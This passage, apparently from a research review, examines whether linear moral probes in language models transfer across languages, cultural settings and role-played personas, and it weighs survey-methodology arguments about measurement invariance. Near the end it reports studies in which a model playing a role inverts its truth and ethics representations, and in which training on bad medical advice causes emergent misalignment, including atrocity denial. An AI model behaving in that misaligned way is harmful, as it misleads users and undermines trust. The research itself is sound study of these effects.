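|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.28 | Chinese | The Confucian concept *ren* adds duties of benevolence and leadership to avoiding harm |
| Loyalty (vice) | −0.29 | Chinese | Betrayal covers failures towards family and group, as well as broken agreements |
| Sanctity (virtue) | +0.30 | English | English training text includes varied religious and theological writing |
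| Authority (virtue) | +0.22 | English | English has a general notion of rank and respect, where Chinese has specific hierarchies |

The virtue side of fairness also transferred better from Chinese. In the remaining four categories, δ was within 0.06 of zero. The vice side of sanctity transferred well in both directions, and Hu and colleagues attribute this result to a reaction against degradation that all cultures share. Cheating, loyalty and defiance of authority transferred poorly in both directions. They conclude that each of these three concepts has the same label in both languages but little shared meaning.

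The pattern is hard to explain by data quantity alone. English dominates in Llama 3.1, so if transfer simply followed the dominant language, δ would be positive in every category, but it is clearly negative for care and betrayal. The probes were trained on more Chinese texts (11,014) than English ones (4,208), which could make the Chinese probes better in general, but then sanctity and authority should not favour English. The two effects could both be present, with different strengths in different categories, but neither alone explains the whole table.

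### Other explanations for the care result

Hu and colleagues offer *ren* as a likely explanation but do not test it directly. One could test it by dividing the Chinese care texts into those that involve *ren* and those about ordinary kindness, then checking whether the English probe's mistakes fall mainly in the *ren* group. In the study's example of a Chinese care text, someone greets an elderly neighbour and asks about her health, which an English speaker would also call caring.

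The Chinese dictionary may simply be broader, whatever the model's concept is like. Its fairness words include a term for clean conduct among Communist Party officials, and its words for betrayal include an old idiom that likens a traitor to a pest. A probe trained on more varied examples usually generalises better. Probes trained on two lists of English care words, one long and varied and the other short and narrow, might show the same asymmetry, so a same-language baseline matters here as well.

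The dictionaries also classify some conduct differently. In one Chinese text, an official accused of corruption turns out to have refused every bribe. The text counts as loyalty because the Chinese dictionary lists the text's idiom for incorruptibility under loyalty, while Western frameworks would usually put the same conduct under fairness. Even if Llama represented refusing a bribe identically in both languages, the English loyalty probe would give the Chinese text a low score, and the study would record an error caused only by the difference between the dictionaries. Similarly, the Chinese data treat leading a demonstration as a vice against authority, while English sources often treat protest as a right.

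Hu and colleagues cite such cases as evidence that meanings have drifted between cultures. They may be right about the speakers, since a dictionary made for Chinese may well reflect how Chinese speakers group virtues. But the labels would differ in this way regardless of Llama's activations.

The bribery example also shows that these probes do not test whether the model's concept of goodness differs between languages. A loyalty probe has to separate loyalty from other virtues, such as care and fairness, as well as from betrayal. Refusing a bribe is labeled as good in both English and Chinese, but as a different virtue in each. A loyalty probe could therefore fail to transfer even if the model had only one concept of goodness. The categories are hard to separate even within one language. A classifier choosing among all ten was right about 66 percent of the time in English and 63 percent in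 Chinese, compared with 10 percent by chance, and it often confused authority with loyalty. Hu and colleagues also computed directions from vice to virtue within each foundation. Comparing those directions between English and Chinese would test more directly whether the concept of goodness differs.

Then there is the threshold. The study reports raw accuracy, so threshold drift can create an apparent difference in breadth. Suppose the two care probes have the same direction, with these invented scores for w·h:

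| Language | Care texts | Other texts | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Chinese | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3 |

The Chinese threshold classifies the English texts perfectly. The English threshold classifies every Chinese text as care, so accuracy on a balanced test is 50 percent, and δ is −0.5. By Hu and colleagues' interpretation, Chinese care would be a much broader concept than English care. Yet within each language, the shared direction ranks every care text above every non-care text, so AUROC would be perfect both ways.

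Finally, Gemini wrote all the sentences, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that people did not check them on a large scale. If Gemini represents Chinese morality too simply, its Chinese sentences will reflect that, and the probes may pick it up. Each pair also had to include its dictionary word, so a probe could learn vocabulary instead of a moral concept. A classifier given only the wording, like the one in *How High Is 0.6?*, would give some idea of how much vocabulary contributes within each language.

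The study was better designed to find cultural differences than earlier studies that used translated material, and the asymmetries it found may partly reflect real cultural differences. But a model with a single concept of goodness could also produce every one of these asymmetries.

### Whether the differences match human ones

If a model learns different moral concepts from the writing of different peoples, those concepts should differ in similar ways to the peoples' moral views. For example, if Germans and Chinese disagree about loyalty, the model's German and Chinese representations of loyalty should reflect that disagreement. There is no reason to expect a misplaced threshold to produce this pattern, so a good match would strongly support the view that the model holds different moral concepts.

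A poor match is harder to interpret, because a model could learn accurately from its text and still disagree with a survey. The people who write online are not a representative sample of a population, and some of the text in a language is translated from another. Vicario and colleagues add that some cultures have digitized much less of their writing than others. Still, repeated failures to find a match weaken the argument for expecting different concepts, which relies on models learning from the cultures behind their text.

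Hämmerl and colleagues made an early attempt at the comparison in English, German, Czech, Arabic and Chinese. They placed verbs in questions such as "Should I …?" and found the main direction along which the resulting activations varied, which ran from bad actions to good ones. Scores along this direction correlated with human ratings at 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the language. Scores in different languages also correlated with each other, from 0.78 for Arabic and Czech to 0.95 for German and English. However, the actions were not chosen to bring out cultural differences, so high agreement was likely.

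Hämmerl and colleagues also trained a separate model for each language as a control. The German and English scores correlated at 0.95 in the multilingual model but at 0.89 between the separate models, and Chinese showed a smaller gap in the same direction. This suggests that English had some influence on how the multilingual model scored other languages.

To see what the disagreements were about, they collected film subtitles with their translations and read the 500 pairs with the largest gaps in each comparison. Most of these gaps looked like mistakes. XLM-R gave a positive score to the German phrase *Pures Gift*, meaning "pure poison", probably because *Gift* looks like the English word "gift". It also gave a high score to a German threat to strangle someone. Someone who saw only the scores might have mistaken these for cultural differences.

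Hämmerl and colleagues used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to compare the models' values with people's. None of the models reproduced the average answers from Germany, the Czech Republic, the United States or China, or even the relative importance that people in each country gave to the foundations. The test was rough, because most of the human samples came from universities and leaned left, and the researchers had to reword many items because the models handled negation badly. They concluded that the models had different moral biases in different languages, but that these did not reliably correspond to human differences. They think a model must match these differences to work faithfully across cultures. They also cite an earlier study by Arora and colleagues, which found mostly very low correlations between models' answers and survey data.

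XLM-R is small by current standards, and newer models contain far more knowledge about the world. Vicario and colleagues tested gpt-4o-mini, which is newer than XLM-R but no longer recent, on 13 questions from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. Respondents rate actions such as divorce, political violence and cheating on taxes from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). The researchers put each question to the model ten times in every language the surveys had used. They then averaged the answers for each country, weighting each language by its share of that country's questionnaires.

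The model's answers varied with language, but not in the way people's answers vary between countries. They matched the surveys best for English-speaking and Western European countries. The gap between "WEIRD" countries (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and the rest was smaller in the model's answers than in the surveys. On abortion, divorce, homosexuality and similar matters, the model's answers stayed near the range typical of WEIRD countries in every language. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of this shift, at one point calling the model stricter than people elsewhere, although WEIRD countries are the more accepting ones. On political violence, which people in nearly every country reject, the model's answers varied more than people's did.

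So the model varied less than people did where people disagree, and more where they largely agree, which is nearly the opposite of what the difference reading predicts. But the method is crude because it treats a language as a culture. It counts Argentina, Chile and Mexico as entirely Spanish-speaking and gives them identical model answers, so it can't detect any moral difference between them.

### Different verdicts, similar reasons

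*One Model, Many Morals* tested mostly newer models, and they matched human communities no better. The poor fit appears in models' verdicts as well as their moral associations. The study used dilemmas that speakers of each of the six languages had judged for themselves, so translation could not explain the results. Models agreed best with English speakers, scoring 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and worst with Hindi speakers, at 0.32. On a different set of dilemmas, answered by Chinese annotators, the models scored higher when they read the dilemmas in Russian or English than in the original Chinese.

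If a prompt in Chinese activated a Chinese concept of right and wrong, we would expect Chinese prompts to give the closest match to Chinese judgements. The result gives no sign of such a concept but doesn't rule one out, because the effect could be masked if the model reads Chinese less well than English.

The models' stated reasons varied less across languages than their verdicts. The study analysed explanations by Qwen-3.5-27B and found that weighing consequences was the dominant approach in five of the six languages, while duty came first in Hindi. Different moral concepts could explain the Hindi result, since earlier research describes a stronger emphasis on duty in South Asia. They explain the Arabic, Chinese and Russian results less well, because the model reasoned in those languages much as it did in English. However, another language model labelled the explanations, and a human expert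 checked only 40 of them. The analysis also covered only the model's outputs, not its activations.

The study concludes that local training text does not necessarily give a model local moral ideas. It searched the public training data of OLMo-2 32B for documents that shared phrases with the model's answers. Among documents with a web address, 89 percent of the matches for Chinese answers were in Chinese, and most came from Chinese cultural sources. Only about 3 percent of the words in the English answers matched training text exactly, and the figures for other languages were similarly low. The paper's conclusion is plausible, but the study traced training data for OLMo and measured the similarity of reasons in a different model, Qwen.

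Clear-cut dilemmas may also understate how much languages differ. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compared moral ratings in nine languages, from Danish to Bengali. Ratings differed more between languages when a story hinted at a failing institution but left the outcome uncertain than when it stated the failure outright. Stories that stated the failure produced no more divergence than stories without institutions. A probe study built from obvious virtues and vices could therefore miss real differences in how a model treats borderline cases. The paper also ranked the languages by institutional quality where people speak them, using a corruption index. Hindi ratings were consistently the most permissive, although Bengali ranked lowest on the index, so the differences again did not closely match human circumstances.

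### One English standard for 75 countries

A model might judge everyone by one moral concept rather than hold many. Ramezani and Xu (2025) looked for signs of this in 12 models in *The discordance between embedded ethics and cultural inference in large language models*. They trained a linear probe to separate right from wrong actions, using about 6,700 descriptions with judgements from people in the United States, Canada and Britain. They then measured how closely the activations for other cultures' norms aligned with the probe's direction from wrong to right.

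The main test used 1,818 short stories about manners in 75 countries. In one, a guest presents flowers with both hands, which is acceptable in Lebanon. Acceptable behaviour that a model wrongly rejected tended to align less with the English ethics direction than behaviour it accepted. In the instruction-tuned 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the correlation between alignment and the tendency to reject was −0.55. Most other models showed the same pattern, with Gemma-2 the main exception. Norms from North America, Europe and Central Asia aligned best with the direction, and those from South Asia, Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa aligned worst.

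Some of this correlation would be expected even without cultural bias, because a direction that separates right from wrong should predict whether a model calls something acceptable. The stories also left out the country, so even a model that had learned Lebanese manners well had little cue to apply them.

A second set of questions named the culture. For example, when asked how people in Poland greet each other, a model might choose the answer with warm smiles and eye contact over the correct answer, a polite nod. In five of the six instruction-tuned models, the wrong answers the model chose aligned more closely with the English ethics direction than the correct answers did. This is better evidence that an English standard influences how these models treat other cultures.

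Ramezani and Xu also added the ethics direction to the activations as the models judged the stories. The models became less likely to reject acceptable norms, but also more likely to approve of unacceptable ones. The direction clearly affects judgements, though much of the effect may come from making the models more likely to say yes in general.

The findings suggest that the model applies a single Anglophone standard, but they don't rule out others. The ethics data and the cultural questions were all in English, and most of the norms concerned manners more than morals. Ramezani and Xu propose building ethics directions from other cultures' judgements. Until someone does, we can't tell whether a model that applies English ethics to a Polish greeting also has a Polish moral direction that the English probe didn't detect.

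### Naming the country

The best match with human differences so far comes from *The Culture Within* (2026). Arif, Danisman and colleagues asked three models about everyday situations, such as what a host should do with a wrapped present, and named the country where each situation took place. For each country, they averaged the activations at the point where the answer begins. They then compared the distances between these averages with the distances between countries in the World Values Survey.

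Across 43 countries, those with similar survey answers also tended to have similar representations inside the models. The correlations were 0.34 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.28 in Gemma-3-12B and 0.52 in Qwen-3.5-27B. These are modest, but they are the kind of evidence needed to argue that a model holds different moral concepts, and they come from activations instead of answers. Naming a country may bring out cultural knowledge that changing the language does not, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

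When the prompt named no country, the models' free-form advice matched the norms of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of other countries. Naming the country reduced the gap to between 7 and 9 points. Naming the United States changed the activations less than naming any other country, as if an American setting were already the default.

The models' knowledge of local norms was also easy to override. When the prompt named a country and stated the opposite of its actual norm, the share of answers that fitted the actual norm fell from 58–75 percent to 16–43 percent. When Arif and colleagues blocked the false statement from influencing the answer inside Llama and Gemma, the share returned almost exactly to its original level, so these models had not lost the knowledge.

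Knowing what people in a country approve of is different from sharing their concept of goodness. A British visitor to Thailand can learn that people there avoid criticising each other openly, and can act on it, without coming to think that open criticism is wrong. The country averages may consist largely of such knowledge and of the models' associations with each country's wealth or religion, both of which are related to survey answers. Arif and colleagues did not compare directions that separate good from bad in different countries. The match they found therefore supports the claim that models represent cultural differences, but does not show whether models represent them as separate moral concepts or as facts about what other people value.

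## The case that non-invariance shows neither

Some survey researchers reject the assumption behind both readings that non-invariance is evidence of either a faulty probe or a different concept. They argue that an instrument can behave differently in two groups even though everyone understands it the same way, and that it may still be good enough to compare the groups.

The political scientist Christian Welzel developed this position while defending the emancipative values index, which combines survey answers on topics such as abortion, gender equality and children's independence into one score for how much people value freedom and equal opportunity. The index does badly on the usual invariance tests. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, Boris Sokolov found that only the index's pro-choice part was comparable across countries.

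In 2021 Welzel, Brunkert, Kruse and Inglehart argued that such failures are largely a mathematical effect of using scales with fixed ends. Groups with extreme averages have little room to vary on these scales, and this changes the correlations between items. Three of them restated the case in *Against the Mainstream* (2023), which says that the earlier work established it with a mathematical proof and an illustration from survey data.

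### How a closed scale squeezes answers

Suppose people in two countries, P and Q, rate divorce and abortion from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). Each person has a general attitude, which is a number. Their answer on divorce is that number plus or minus 1 at random. Their answer on abortion is two points below that number, again plus or minus 1 at random.

Half the people in country P have an attitude of 6 and half have an attitude of 8. In country Q, which is more conservative, the attitudes are 2 and 4. People in both countries understand the questions the same way, and their attitudes vary by the same amount. Some people in Q would rate abortion at −1 if they could, but the lowest answer on the form is 1.

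| | Country P | Country Q |
|---|---|---|
| Divorce answers | 5, 7 or 9 | 1, 3 or 5 |
| Abortion answers without a limit | 3, 5 or 7 | −1, 1 or 3 |
| Abortion answers on the form | 3, 5 or 7 | 1 or 3 |
| Loading of divorce | 1 | 1 |
| Loading of abortion | 1 | 0.5 |
| Correlation between the items | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Average of both items | 6 | 2.25 |

The abortion item's loading halves because people in Q with an attitude of 2 all answer 1, while those with an attitude of 4 answer 1 or 3, for an average of 2. A two-point rise in attitude therefore raises the average answer by only one point. If attitudes in Q were another two points lower, everyone would answer 1 on abortion, and the item would not correlate with any other item.

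Abortion means the same thing in Q as in P, but with a few more items like divorce, a test of metric invariance would detect the change in loading, and a researcher might conclude that the meaning differs. The index also remains useful, because it puts P ahead by 3.75 points when the true gap is 4.

Welzel's critics reply that this is a problem with one kind of factor analysis. In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) point out that there are other kinds for answers in ordered categories. These methods treat an answer of 1 as a range, covering everyone at or below the lowest cut-off, and estimate how the underlying attitudes are related. They remove much of the problem when the squeezing is moderate, but they have to assume how attitudes are distributed (usually a bell curve) and can't help if everyone gives the same answer.

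The example also doesn't show how much real non-invariance comes from squeezing. Countries disagree sharply about abortion, divorce and homosexuality, so squeezing should affect the pro-choice items among the most, yet they are the ones that Sokolov found comparable. The comparison is imperfect because some other items in the index offer only a few possible answers and may be easier to squeeze, but it suggests that squeezing is only part of the explanation.

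### Whether the trait causes the answers

Welzel and his colleagues also question whether the tests suit their index at all. The factor model from the first section is reflective, meaning that the trait causes the answers. Anxiety, for example, causes both worry and lost sleep, so the two should go together. In a formative measure, the answers make up the thing measured:

index = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + disturbance

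Here the x's are the answers and the a's are their weights. *A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires* (2025) explains that a reflective model has measurement error in each answer, while a formative model has a disturbance in the construct, which accounts for whatever the items leave out.

Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, gives alcohol consumption as an example of a formative measure. Researchers can add up units of beer, wine and spirits without expecting people who drink more of one to drink more of the others. Suppose people who drink more beer in one country also tend to drink more wine, while people in another country drink one instead of the other. A factor model would have different loadings in the two countries, but the totals would still be comparable.

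The choice of model therefore decides whether invariance is required. If emancipative values cause the answers, a changed loading means that an item relates differently to those values. But the items don't have to correlate if the index is simply their total, so a test of their correlations is irrelevant. A formative measure still has requirements. The alcohol totals would be misleading if a glass of wine were twice as large in one country, and the correlations between drinks might not reveal the difference.

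Meuleman and colleagues object that Welzel's group chose the formative model without enough theoretical argument and did not discuss how hard such measures are to validate. In *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, the sociologist Maksim Rudnev made a similar objection to earlier work by Welzel and Inglehart. He argues that no result can count against a formative index, because when the answers correlate weakly in some country, the researcher can say that its people have not yet formed the value clearly. He also finds the scores ambiguous, because if the index combines tolerance of homosexuality with valuing children's independence, a score of 0.5 could mean a lot of either one or a moderate amount of both. He adds that Welzel once defended the index by showing that its items had similar loadings in ten cultural zones, which is an argument from the reflective model.

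Welzel replied in a 2016 post on Rudnev's website, *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*. He said that researchers who insist on internal coherence often reject a measure despite its strong links with what it should predict.

Alcohol consumption is a total by definition, but values are harder to treat as totals. Researchers usually use a value to explain why someone approves of divorce, and a total of the person's answers can't explain one of those answers. Using emancipative values as an explanation in this way requires something closer to the reflective model, which makes the invariance tests relevant again.

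### Whether expected correlations are enough

Welzel's alternative to invariance testing is to check a measure against its nomological network, the relations a theory predicts between the measure and other variables. For instance, if emancipative values spread with education and support democracy, national scores should correlate with both. *Against the Mainstream* says that the index performs well by this standard despite its non-invariance, which it calls "inconsequential" for the index's power to explain and predict.

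The idea is old in psychology. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl recommended in 1955 that researchers use such networks to quantify how well a test measures what it is meant to measure, but that few have done so.

Meuleman and colleagues think the proposal is circular, because comparing national scores with national education levels already assumes that the scores are comparable. For example, suppose people in three countries value freedom equally, with a true score of 5 in each, but better-educated people recognise the answer a survey researcher hopes to hear. If this adds 0, 1 and 2 points, from the least to the most educated country, the countries score 5, 6 and 7. The scores correlate perfectly with education, as the theory predicts, although the countries don't differ in how much they value freedom. Bias can also hide a real relation.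 If the true scores are 5, 6 and 7 and the bias adds 2, 1 and 0, every country scores 7.

Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) make this the main point of their reply, *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias*. They concede that factor tests can mislead when the data violate the tests' assumptions, but argue that correlations that match a theory can still contain bias. They support this with two simulations, earlier research on intelligence and on response styles (habits such as agreeing with statements regardless of their content), and data on the World Values Survey's choice index. That index covers the pro-choice items, the part of emancipative values that Sokolov found comparable. If both findings are right, a measure can pass an invariance test, correlate as theory predicts, and still be biased.

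*The mismeasure of comparability*, a later simulation study, examined how correlations between countries change when the items' intercepts or thresholds shift. The shifts weakened the correlations and made them unstable. They also inflated correlations when the bias ran in the same direction as the trait and suppressed them when it ran in the opposite direction. A researcher who sees only the final correlation cannot tell which of these effects occurred.

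In their rejoinder, Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert maintain both of their claims. The claim about arithmetic holds up better, at least where averages differ widely on a closed scale. In those cases, a failed test does not show that people understand the items differently, but the argument doesn't apply to a measure that fails between countries with similar averages. The claim that the failure is inconsequential is weaker. Good predictions are some evidence that a measure works, but as Fischer and colleagues argue, they can't rule out a bias that produces the same predictions.

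### Where the dispute has gone since

Some psychologists have since argued against invariance tests on practical grounds. In a 2024 paper that Bratt quotes, Funder and Gardiner object to the "prohibitionist tone" of the discussion. They fear that researchers who collect data in several countries will find it harder to publish than those who stay on their home campus and never face the question of invariance. *The mismeasure of culture*, the abstract of a talk, traces the demand for invariance to concerns about fairness when institutions select individuals. It argues that these concerns are mostly irrelevant to comparing cultures, where group-level external validity is enough.

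Bratt tested the practical argument on the European Social Survey, using 11 rounds of data on trust from 39 countries and almost 547,000 respondents. He compared each country's simple average over three questions with a factor score that corrects for non-invariance. Within each round, the two correlated at 0.98 or higher. They agreed less well on changes over time within one country, with a correlation of only 0.79 for political trust in Belgium. The simple averages also made the results look more certain than they were.

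This supports using simple scores to describe differences between countries, but the trust questions did not depart far from invariance, so the study provides little evidence about measures that do. Funder and Gardiner also object to this kind of comparison because treating the factor scores as the benchmark assumes they are the better measure.

Bratt's other result is a problem for defenders of invariance testing. During the COVID-19 pandemic, nine of 31 countries replaced interviewers with self-completed questionnaires. Reported trust fell in those countries and rose again when the interviewers returned, while the other countries had no such drop. Bratt attributes the fall to people giving less flattering answers when no interviewer is present, though the nine countries chose to switch and may have differed from the rest in other ways. The invariance test did not detect the change. It classed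 6.9 percent of the parameters for social trust as non-invariant in that round, which was lower than in the round before (7.6 percent) or the round after (11.4 percent).

A likely reason is that all the answers fell together. A factor model separates the trait from the peculiarities of each item by comparing items, so when every item shifts by the same amount, the shift appears in the model as a change in the trait. The squeeze in country Q was detectable only because it affected answers about abortion and not those about divorce.

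Passing an invariance test therefore doesn't guarantee that scores are comparable, and failing one doesn't show that they aren't. *Don't let MI be misunderstood* recommends that researchers draw a causal diagram of what might have produced the non-invariance, such as translation, schooling or a real difference in the trait, and include those causes in their models. The meaning of a failed test then depends on what researchers find when they investigate its causes.

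### What carries over to probes

These survey researchers were not writing about the activations of language models, so applying their arguments to moral probes is a matter of inference.

The arithmetic argument applies only partly to probes. A probe's raw score, w·h − t, has no upper or lower limit, so differences between scores aren't compressed near a limit. But some studies convert the score into a probability, which must lie between 0 and 1. In language A from the first section, good and bad texts scored 4 and 2, compared with 1 and −1 in English, so the gap is two points in both languages. As probabilities, the English scores become 0.73 and 0.27, a gap of 0.46, while those in language A become 0.98 and 0.88, a gap of only 0.10. The probe seems to separate good from bad much less well in language A, although the difference in the activations is the same. Researchers can avoid this problem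 by comparing raw scores.

A model's ratings on a closed scale have the same problem. For political violence, national averages in the surveys presumably lie close to 1 and have little room to differ. Slightly higher ratings from a model would have more room to vary, so the scale alone could explain some of the extra variation Vicario and colleagues found in the model's answers.

Squeezing can't explain failures in pair accuracy, which depends on the order of raw scores. It also doesn't explain the asymmetries that Hu and colleagues found between English and Chinese, because a probe's accuracy at a given threshold is the same for raw scores and probabilities. So for most of the evidence on moral probes, squeezing can't support the view that non-invariance shows neither faulty measurement nor different moral concepts.

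A probe is not clearly a reflective or a formative measure. Its score is a weighted sum of coordinates, like a formative index, but researchers tend to interpret it reflectively, as a sign that the model represents a text as good and that this representation shapes the activations. The weights come from neither theory, because training fits them to the labels.

The requirements therefore depend on what the probe is for. Whether a model has the same concept of goodness in English and Swahili is a question about what underlies the activations, and non-invariance is relevant to it but does not settle it. Someone who wants to filter harmful text needs only a score that identifies it, and can train a separate probe for each language without asking whether the concepts match. But a filter also makes decisions about individual texts, much like the decisions about individual people that invariance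 tests were designed to check. If the English threshold rejects twice as many harmless texts in Swahili as in English, Swahili speakers are worse off, even if the average scores for the two languages match a theory.

Welzel's preferred test would be whether a moral direction relates to other things as it should in each language. For example, scores might fall as the harm in a story becomes more serious. Fischer's objection applies here too. A probe that responds to pleasant wording would also give lower scores to stories about serious harm, because they contain more unpleasant words, and it could do so in every language. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), which is about benchmarks of ability, describes two standard requirements that would help. Measures of the same thing should correlate, and they should correlate less with measures of something else.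 A goodness probe would fail the second requirement if it correlated as strongly with a sentiment probe as with another goodness probe.

Expected correlations may also be too easy to find in a language model. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) had 14 Llama and Qwen models simulate the questionnaire answers of 272 people. The models reproduced the correlations between the human scales but exaggerated them, even after a correction for measurement error. This exaggeration may not extend to activations or to moral traits, since it was found in the models' answers and the human data came from one sample of Taiwanese students. But a model trained on human writing has presumably learned which traits people expect to go together, so its moral scores may correlate as a theory predicts only because the model has learned the theory.

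Labels give probe researchers one advantage over survey researchers. When every answer in a survey shifts together, as in the pandemic round, researchers can't tell from the answers whether the trait or the measurement has changed. Probe researchers can detect a uniform shift like the one in language A, because the probe starts to misclassify labelled texts. But this helps only as far as the labels are comparable across languages.

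## What changes inside a model when it plays another character

Personas give a cleaner test of whether a moral probe transfers than languages do. Moving a probe from English to Swahili changes the wording, the grammar and the language's share of the training data all at once. With personas, the same English sentence can follow a prompt to answer as a pacifist or as a warlord, so any difference in its score must come from the prompt. The correct labels are harder to decide, though, because if the warlord approves of a massacre, it isn't obvious whether an accurate probe should score the massacre as good.

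### Three things a probe might read

Suppose a model plays a crooked merchant, and a user asks whether it is fine to cheat a customer. A moral probe might pick up at least three things from the model's activations. The first is endorsed goodness, which is what the model itself represents as good. The second is attributed goodness, which is what the model represents the merchant as sincerely calling good. The third is the expected answer, which is the reply that fits the conversation, in this case "yes".

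Without a persona, all three normally agree. The model represents cheating as bad, the default assistant calls it bad, and the expected answer is "no". A probe trained on ordinary conversations could learn any of the three, or a mixture, and its accuracy on those conversations would not show which it had learned. The three differ in other situations, such as "opposite day", a children's game in which everyone says the reverse of what they mean.

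| Situation | Endorsed: is cheating good? | Attributed: does the speaker think it is good? | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | No | No | No |
| Opposite day | No | No | Yes |
| Crooked merchant | No, unless the role has changed this | Yes | Yes |

A probe that reverses on opposite day must depend at least partly on the expected answer. If it does not reverse on opposite day but does for the merchant, either it tracks what the model takes the merchant to consider good, or playing the merchant has changed what the model itself represents as good.

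Some evidence suggests that models represent different viewpoints separately. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment on two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, using stories in which a character has a false belief. Probes could separately recover what the character believed and what an all-knowing reader would know. Later work found that the models' representation of the reader's view was fairly stable, while their representation of the character's view shifted with irrelevant changes to the prompt. These experiments tested beliefs about facts, so they don't show that models separate moral viewpoints in the same way.

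### The opposite-day test

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, had Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, play opposite day. They used yes/no questions about ethics and about basic facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They ran each question through the model twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activation at the answer word. They then trained two linear probes, one for ethics and one for factuality, to separate right answers from wrong ones. The training prompts contained no earlier conversation.

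They summarised each result with a margin score:

margin = Σ [φ(q, right answer) − φ(q, wrong answer)]

Here φ is the probe's raw score, and the sum runs over all the questions q. The margin is positive if right answers score higher overall and negative if wrong answers do. The threshold cancels out, as it does in pair accuracy, so threshold drift can't make the margin negative.

In the opposite-day script, the user tells the model to give the opposite of every real answer. The script then shows the model answering two factual questions absurdly, in one case by placing all the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. After these three exchanges, the margins for both factuality and ethics had turned negative. The ethics direction reversed even though the script contained no example of a reversed moral answer. The same reversals appeared in Qwen3 14B, with more noise.

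The simplest explanation is that the ethics probe tracked the expected answer, since opposite day doesn't give the model a new moral outlook to adopt, or a character with one. Lampinen and colleagues similarly suggest that the directions may track which behaviour is correct in the conversation, which usually matches the true or ethical answer because developers train chat models to respond that way. Someone who saw only the negative ethics margin might have concluded that the model had adopted an inverted morality.

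To repair the factuality probe, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day versions of the factual questions to its training data and kept the true answers as labels. A two-dimensional example shows why this can work. The first coordinate is 1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, and the second is 1 for an expected answer and −1 for an unexpected one.

| | True answer | False answer | Scores with w = (1, 2) | Scores with w = (1, 0) |
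|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | 3 and −3 | 1 and −1 |
| Opposite day | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | −1 and 1 | 1 and −1 |

Both probes classify every ordinary question correctly, so training on ordinary questions alone can't rule out w = (1, 2). That probe reverses the labels on opposite-day questions, and adding opposite-day examples to the training data moves the weights towards (1, 0).

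Lampinen and colleagues did not repair the ethics probe, so their only result about morality comes from a probe that probably mixed ethics with the expected answer. A repaired probe might have kept working when the model played another character.

### Why some answers still reversed

The repaired factuality probe still failed in longer conversations. In one, the assistant claims to be conscious. In another, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Lampinen and colleagues replayed both conversations to Gemma as its own history, though it had written neither. The probe's scores for generic questions stayed roughly the same, but on questions about the conversation's topic, it now scored false answers above true ones.

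Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way. Its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8 percent to zero after the chakra conversation, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99 to 95 percent.

Attributed truth, or what the speaker believes, could explain why the repair worked for generic questions but not for topical ones. On opposite day, the speaker still knows that sound can't travel through a vacuum but says otherwise. Opposite-day training therefore stops a probe from tracking what the speaker says, but not what the speaker believes. Because a guru has unusual beliefs about chakras but ordinary ones about sound, a probe that tracks the speaker's beliefs would still work on opposite day and on the guru's physics answers but reverse on the guru's chakra answers, as was observed.

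This explanation is an inference. The role might instead have changed what the model itself represents as true. If so, the change was easy to undo, since the scores switched back and forth with the speaker in a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious. Two science-fiction stories, one of them about a language model that becomes conscious, had much less effect than conversations in which the model played a part. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the shifts come from playing a role rather than from a more fundamental change in the model's knowledge.

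They tested only a few conversations. They also took their readings after the answer word, so they can't show that these directions influence which answer the model gives.

### Historical characters and false beliefs

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, chose statements that separate truth from attributed belief. They had models, mainly Llama 3.3 70B, play 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and a generic Athenian chronicler. For each character they generated 120 "era-believed" statements, which are false statements that the character would probably have accepted. One of Darwin's is that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light waves. They also generated 120 "era-false" statements, which are false statements on matching topics that the character would have rejected.

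Both sets of statements are false today. When the model plays Darwin, a probe that tracks what the character believes is true should score the era-believed statements higher, but a probe that tracks only truth should not.

The truth probe came from 1,600 plain statements, half of them true. Sturgeon and colleagues put its scores on a common scale:

calibrated score = (s − F) / (T − F)

where s is a statement's raw score, and F and T are the average scores of false and true statements. A typical falsehood scores 0 and a typical truth scores 1. They then measured how far false statements moved along this scale after three kinds of further training.

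| Training | False statements tested | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers | Era-believed | +0.05 |
| Deeper character training | Era-believed | +0.12 |
| Training that causes emergent misalignment | Denial of atrocities and praise for those responsible | +0.28 |

The deeper character training starts from a short description of the character's voice and worldview. It trains the model to prefer in-character replies to its usual ones, then trains it on self-descriptions written as the character. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour caused by training on a narrow set of bad examples. Here, after training on bad medical advice, Llama gave misaligned answers to 6 percent of open-ended questions on other subjects.

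Persona fine-tuning changed what the models said much more than it changed the truth scores. The fine-tuned models answered questions about their identity in character 98 percent of the time. But when a user challenged a claim believed in the character's era by saying many experts disagreed, the models defended it only 14 percent of the time. They often withdrew the claim while staying in character. After the deeper training, models defended such claims 62 percent of the time, and the misaligned Llama defended 56 percent of its false claims.

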